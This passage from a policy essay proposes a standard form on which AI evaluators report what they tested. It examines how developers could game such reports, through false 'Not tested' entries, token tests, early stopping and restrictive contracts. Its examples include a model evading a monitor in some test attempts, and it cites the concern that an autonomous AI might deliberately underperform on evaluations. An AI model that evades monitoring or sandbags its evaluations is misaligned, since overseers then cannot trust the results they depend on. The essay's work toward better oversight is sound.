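Falsely marking a domain "Not tested" would be tempting because outsiders have so little evidence to check the entry against. The people who ran the test are probably best placed to expose the lie. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels and bounties for whistleblowers. They also suggest random checks of logs and structured comparisons between a company's public and private documents. For a template, such a comparison could take fairly little work. An auditor could search the company's internal test reports for each listed domain and ask about any that appear there but are marked "Not tested" on the form.

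Current fines would be too small even if auditors caught more false entries. In the earlier example, a developer saved $50 million by hiding a bad result. If auditors checked every entry and caught 80% of the false ones, the penalty would have to exceed $62.5 million to deter a developer that cared only about money, which is far above California's maximum. A developer may well fear losing customers more than a fine, which is a reason to publish the auditors' findings.

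### Token tests and tests that stop early

A developer with no cyberattack result to report could produce one in an afternoon. It might give its model a single attempt at each of 20 hacking tasks, with no tools, and truthfully report that the model solved four. Real attackers can try again. If the model had a 20% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would solve about 67% of the tasks when given five attempts at each (1 − 0.8^5).

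Outsiders can't easily tell whether a weak test was deliberate, but they can compare how much effort developers report. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) did this for eight companies, using the Code's requirements as a benchmark. Anthropic, for example, had reported flexible limits on how much text Claude Sonnet 4.5 could process in cyber tests, and scores based on five attempts in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code requires evaluators to get at least as much out of a model as the relevant attackers could, so a token test done in an afternoon would breach it. The template's "Result" entry should include the number of attempts, the tools available and the time spent, so that readers can recognise a token test.

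Early stopping is harder to handle because the correct entry depends on what counts as a test. Suppose Larkfield plans 100 attempts at evading a monitor, and the developer ends its access after 60, four of which succeeded. If the form recognised only completed tests, Larkfield could enter "Not tested" and leave out the four successes. The template should count a test as having run once the model receives its first task. Larkfield would then have to enter "Inconclusive" and report four successes in 60 attempts.

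An evaluator could also stop testing early, while the results look good. If the model's true success rate is 7%, there is a 48% chance that it will fail all of the first ten attempts, and an evaluator who stopped there could report that it never succeeded. The template should therefore require a 95% confidence interval, which in this case would run from 0% to 31%. If the evaluator had registered a plan for 100 attempts, readers could also see that 90 were missing.

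### Broad domains and untested models

If a domain is broad enough, a developer can fill in its entry with one result and leave out other risks. Brundage and colleagues sort risks into four categories, one of which is intentional misuse. Those categories are reasonable for planning an audit of a whole company, but they would make a poor template because a developer could enter a cyberattack result under misuse and never mention biological weapons. A separate line for each risk that needs its own test prevents this.

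Dividing the domains finely doesn't help if the evaluator tested the wrong model, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". A company may have internal research models, previews for partners and versions tuned for particular customers, so an audit of its safest public product could be accurate while a riskier system went unexamined. If the form names the exact version tested, readers can at least see that the results cover only that version. At AAL-2, auditors would also compare statistical signatures to confirm that customers are using the model that was tested.

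Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The exercise covered whole companies and wasn't tied to product releases, so it could include systems that a report on one public model would miss. But the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so readers can't use the report to confirm that nothing was left out.

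### Boilerplate reasons

Corporate governance offers the closest precedent for letting organisations explain an omission. Since the 1990s, companies listed in London have had to follow a governance code or explain why they don't, a rule known as "comply or explain". For example, a company whose chief executive also chairs the board must explain why.

"Comply or explain" codes seem to have been better at raising compliance than at producing useful explanations. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code frequently gave standard explanations from which investors could learn little. The European Commission reported in 2011 that companies across several member states gave insufficient explanations in over 60% of the cases where they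 had departed from a recommendation.

Template entries could easily become boilerplate too, with "Not tested: low priority" beside manipulation in every report a developer publishes. The fixed list of reasons might encourage this, since ticking "access" takes no thought. It is better to ask for facts that someone could disprove, such as the dates in Larkfield's entry on automated AI research. A developer that disputed those dates could produce its emails. Software could also flag any reason a company copied word for word from its previous report.

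Scoring can also reward specific reasons for withholding information. In its transparency index, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) asks AI developers how they pay for licensed data. A developer earns the point by describing the payments or by stating that a contract forbids disclosure. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI disclosed nothing on this question and scored zero. It would have earned the point if it had cited a contractual ban, even without describing any payments.

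OpenAI explained its decisions more fully for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Before releasing the model, it asked outside assessors to review its methods for estimating the worst a malicious user could do with it. OpenAI then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. Readers can dispute reasons like these more easily than they can dispute "low priority".

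### Contracts that keep a domain out

A developer can avoid a bad result from outside evaluators by never agreeing to the test. The entry would then truthfully read "Not tested", so checking it against records would find no contradiction. Restrictions on outside evaluators are well documented, unlike false entries.

Time is the simplest restriction. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4, whereas the Code gives 20 working days as an example. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design a new test or rerun one that failed, so they tend to use tests they already have. Domains without an established test will be affected most.

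Access to employees also matters, particularly for finding out about tests that were never included in a report. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The programme that followed in November was narrower, according to NPR. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. That may work well for ordinary questions, but an engineer who knew of an unreported test would probably be less willing to talk once the company was involved.

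Developers sometimes have a technical reason for not asking outsiders to run a test. OpenAI asked for a review of its methods for gpt-oss because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat its experiments. On a template, the reviewers should enter "Not tested" and add that they reviewed the developer's methods, so that readers don't mistake the review for a second measurement.

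Confidentiality terms can make it hard for evaluators to report what they didn't test. Under the terms that OpenAI published, an evaluator might need permission even to write "Not tested, because our contract excluded it". OpenAI has allowed some evaluators to be more open. Transluce, for example, has promised to publish refused requests. But a template shouldn't depend on a developer's goodwill, so a regulator that required the template could also require every testing contract to let the evaluator complete it.

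Evaluators can sometimes get around a restrictive contract. Another of OpenAI's excerpts exempts non-commercial academic results from prior approval if they come from the publicly available version of a model. If Larkfield's contract had a similar exception, it could sign up as an ordinary customer after release and run the missing test, though too late to affect the release. Charnock and colleagues also warn that safeguards on public versions can hide a model's capabilities, and that usage limits can leave evaluators with too little data.

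Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite financial auditing standards under which an accountant who can't get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Readers of a template could do the same. An entry of "Not tested" should worry them more if the developer refused access than if Larkfield had no biologist. In fairness, the developer should be able to add its explanation on the same line. The Code already lets evaluators tell the AI Office directly what access they received, which is safer than relying on the developer's account.

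### The burden on small evaluators

Registering plans, storing outputs and answering auditors' questions would be a minor burden for OpenAI but could be a serious one for an organisation with two staff. If small evaluators stopped testing because of the paperwork, there would be fewer outside tests to report.

Most of these records already exist. Larkfield has a contract, has sent or received invoices, and couldn't have scored the model without keeping the outputs. The extra work is mainly registering a plan and not deleting records. Standard forms can reduce that work. METR (2025) published an outline for developers' safety frameworks that follows the EU Code and has headings for model reports and record keeping. A similar outline for evaluators would save each of them from inventing one. The Code also lets smaller developers give less detail in their Model Reports, and a template could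 give evaluators the same allowance.

Full audits are too expensive to impose on small evaluators, since even an AAL-1 audit could cost more than the testing. They make more sense for developers, which can better afford them and have more to hide. A regulator could check evaluators by requesting the records behind a few randomly chosen entries each year.

Storage is a harder problem, because Larkfield's biology transcripts might help somebody make a weapon and a small office may be easier to break into than a large laboratory. It would be safer for Larkfield to deposit hazardous outputs with Northgate, the government laboratory in the earlier example, and keep only the digital fingerprint.

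### When readers take a complete form as proof of safety

A form with eight filled lines looks thorough, so a busy customer may conclude that the model is safe. Brundage and colleagues similarly fear that audits could become "a checkbox exercise".

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, explain why even honest results can mislead. Evaluations rest on assumptions that reports often leave unstated. Applied to Larkfield's cyberattack entry, in which the model solved none of the ten hardest exercises, the main ones would be:

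- Larkfield considered all the important ways in which the model could help an attacker.
- A model that fails the hardest exercises would also fail at a serious real attack.
- Larkfield got the model's best performance.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify such assumptions for misuse by people, because experts can study what attackers do. They are much more pessimistic about loss of control. An AI system acting on its own might find a route that no human considered, or one that doesn't require the skills tested. It might also underperform on purpose. So although Larkfield's 7% shows that the model can sometimes evade monitoring, it isn't a reliable upper limit on how often the model could do so.

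They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review the justifications, and halt development when these are inadequate. They say many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, so a strict version would stop a great deal of AI development. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and consider that appropriate for dangerous systems. A regulator that disagreed could still require the justifications and expert review without the halt. Requiring each "Result" to state what it can't rule out already discloses some assumptions, and adding a line for the assumption most likely to be wrong would disclose more.

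Reports can give false reassurance with or without a template. Larkfield's first report, which had no template, would have reassured a hurried reader at least as much as a complete form would. But a complete form shows the reader which entries aren't results. Publishers of templates can help by not combining the entries into an overall score, which could hide one alarming result among seven reassuring ones.

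Entries should also expire. Under the Code, developers must tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would undermine their reasons for releasing a model. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update the report and include a log of what changed and why. A template could apply the same rule to each line. If the developer gave Larkfield's model a new set of hacking tools in June, the cyberattack result from March would stay on the form with its date, and the entry for the current version would change to "Not tested".
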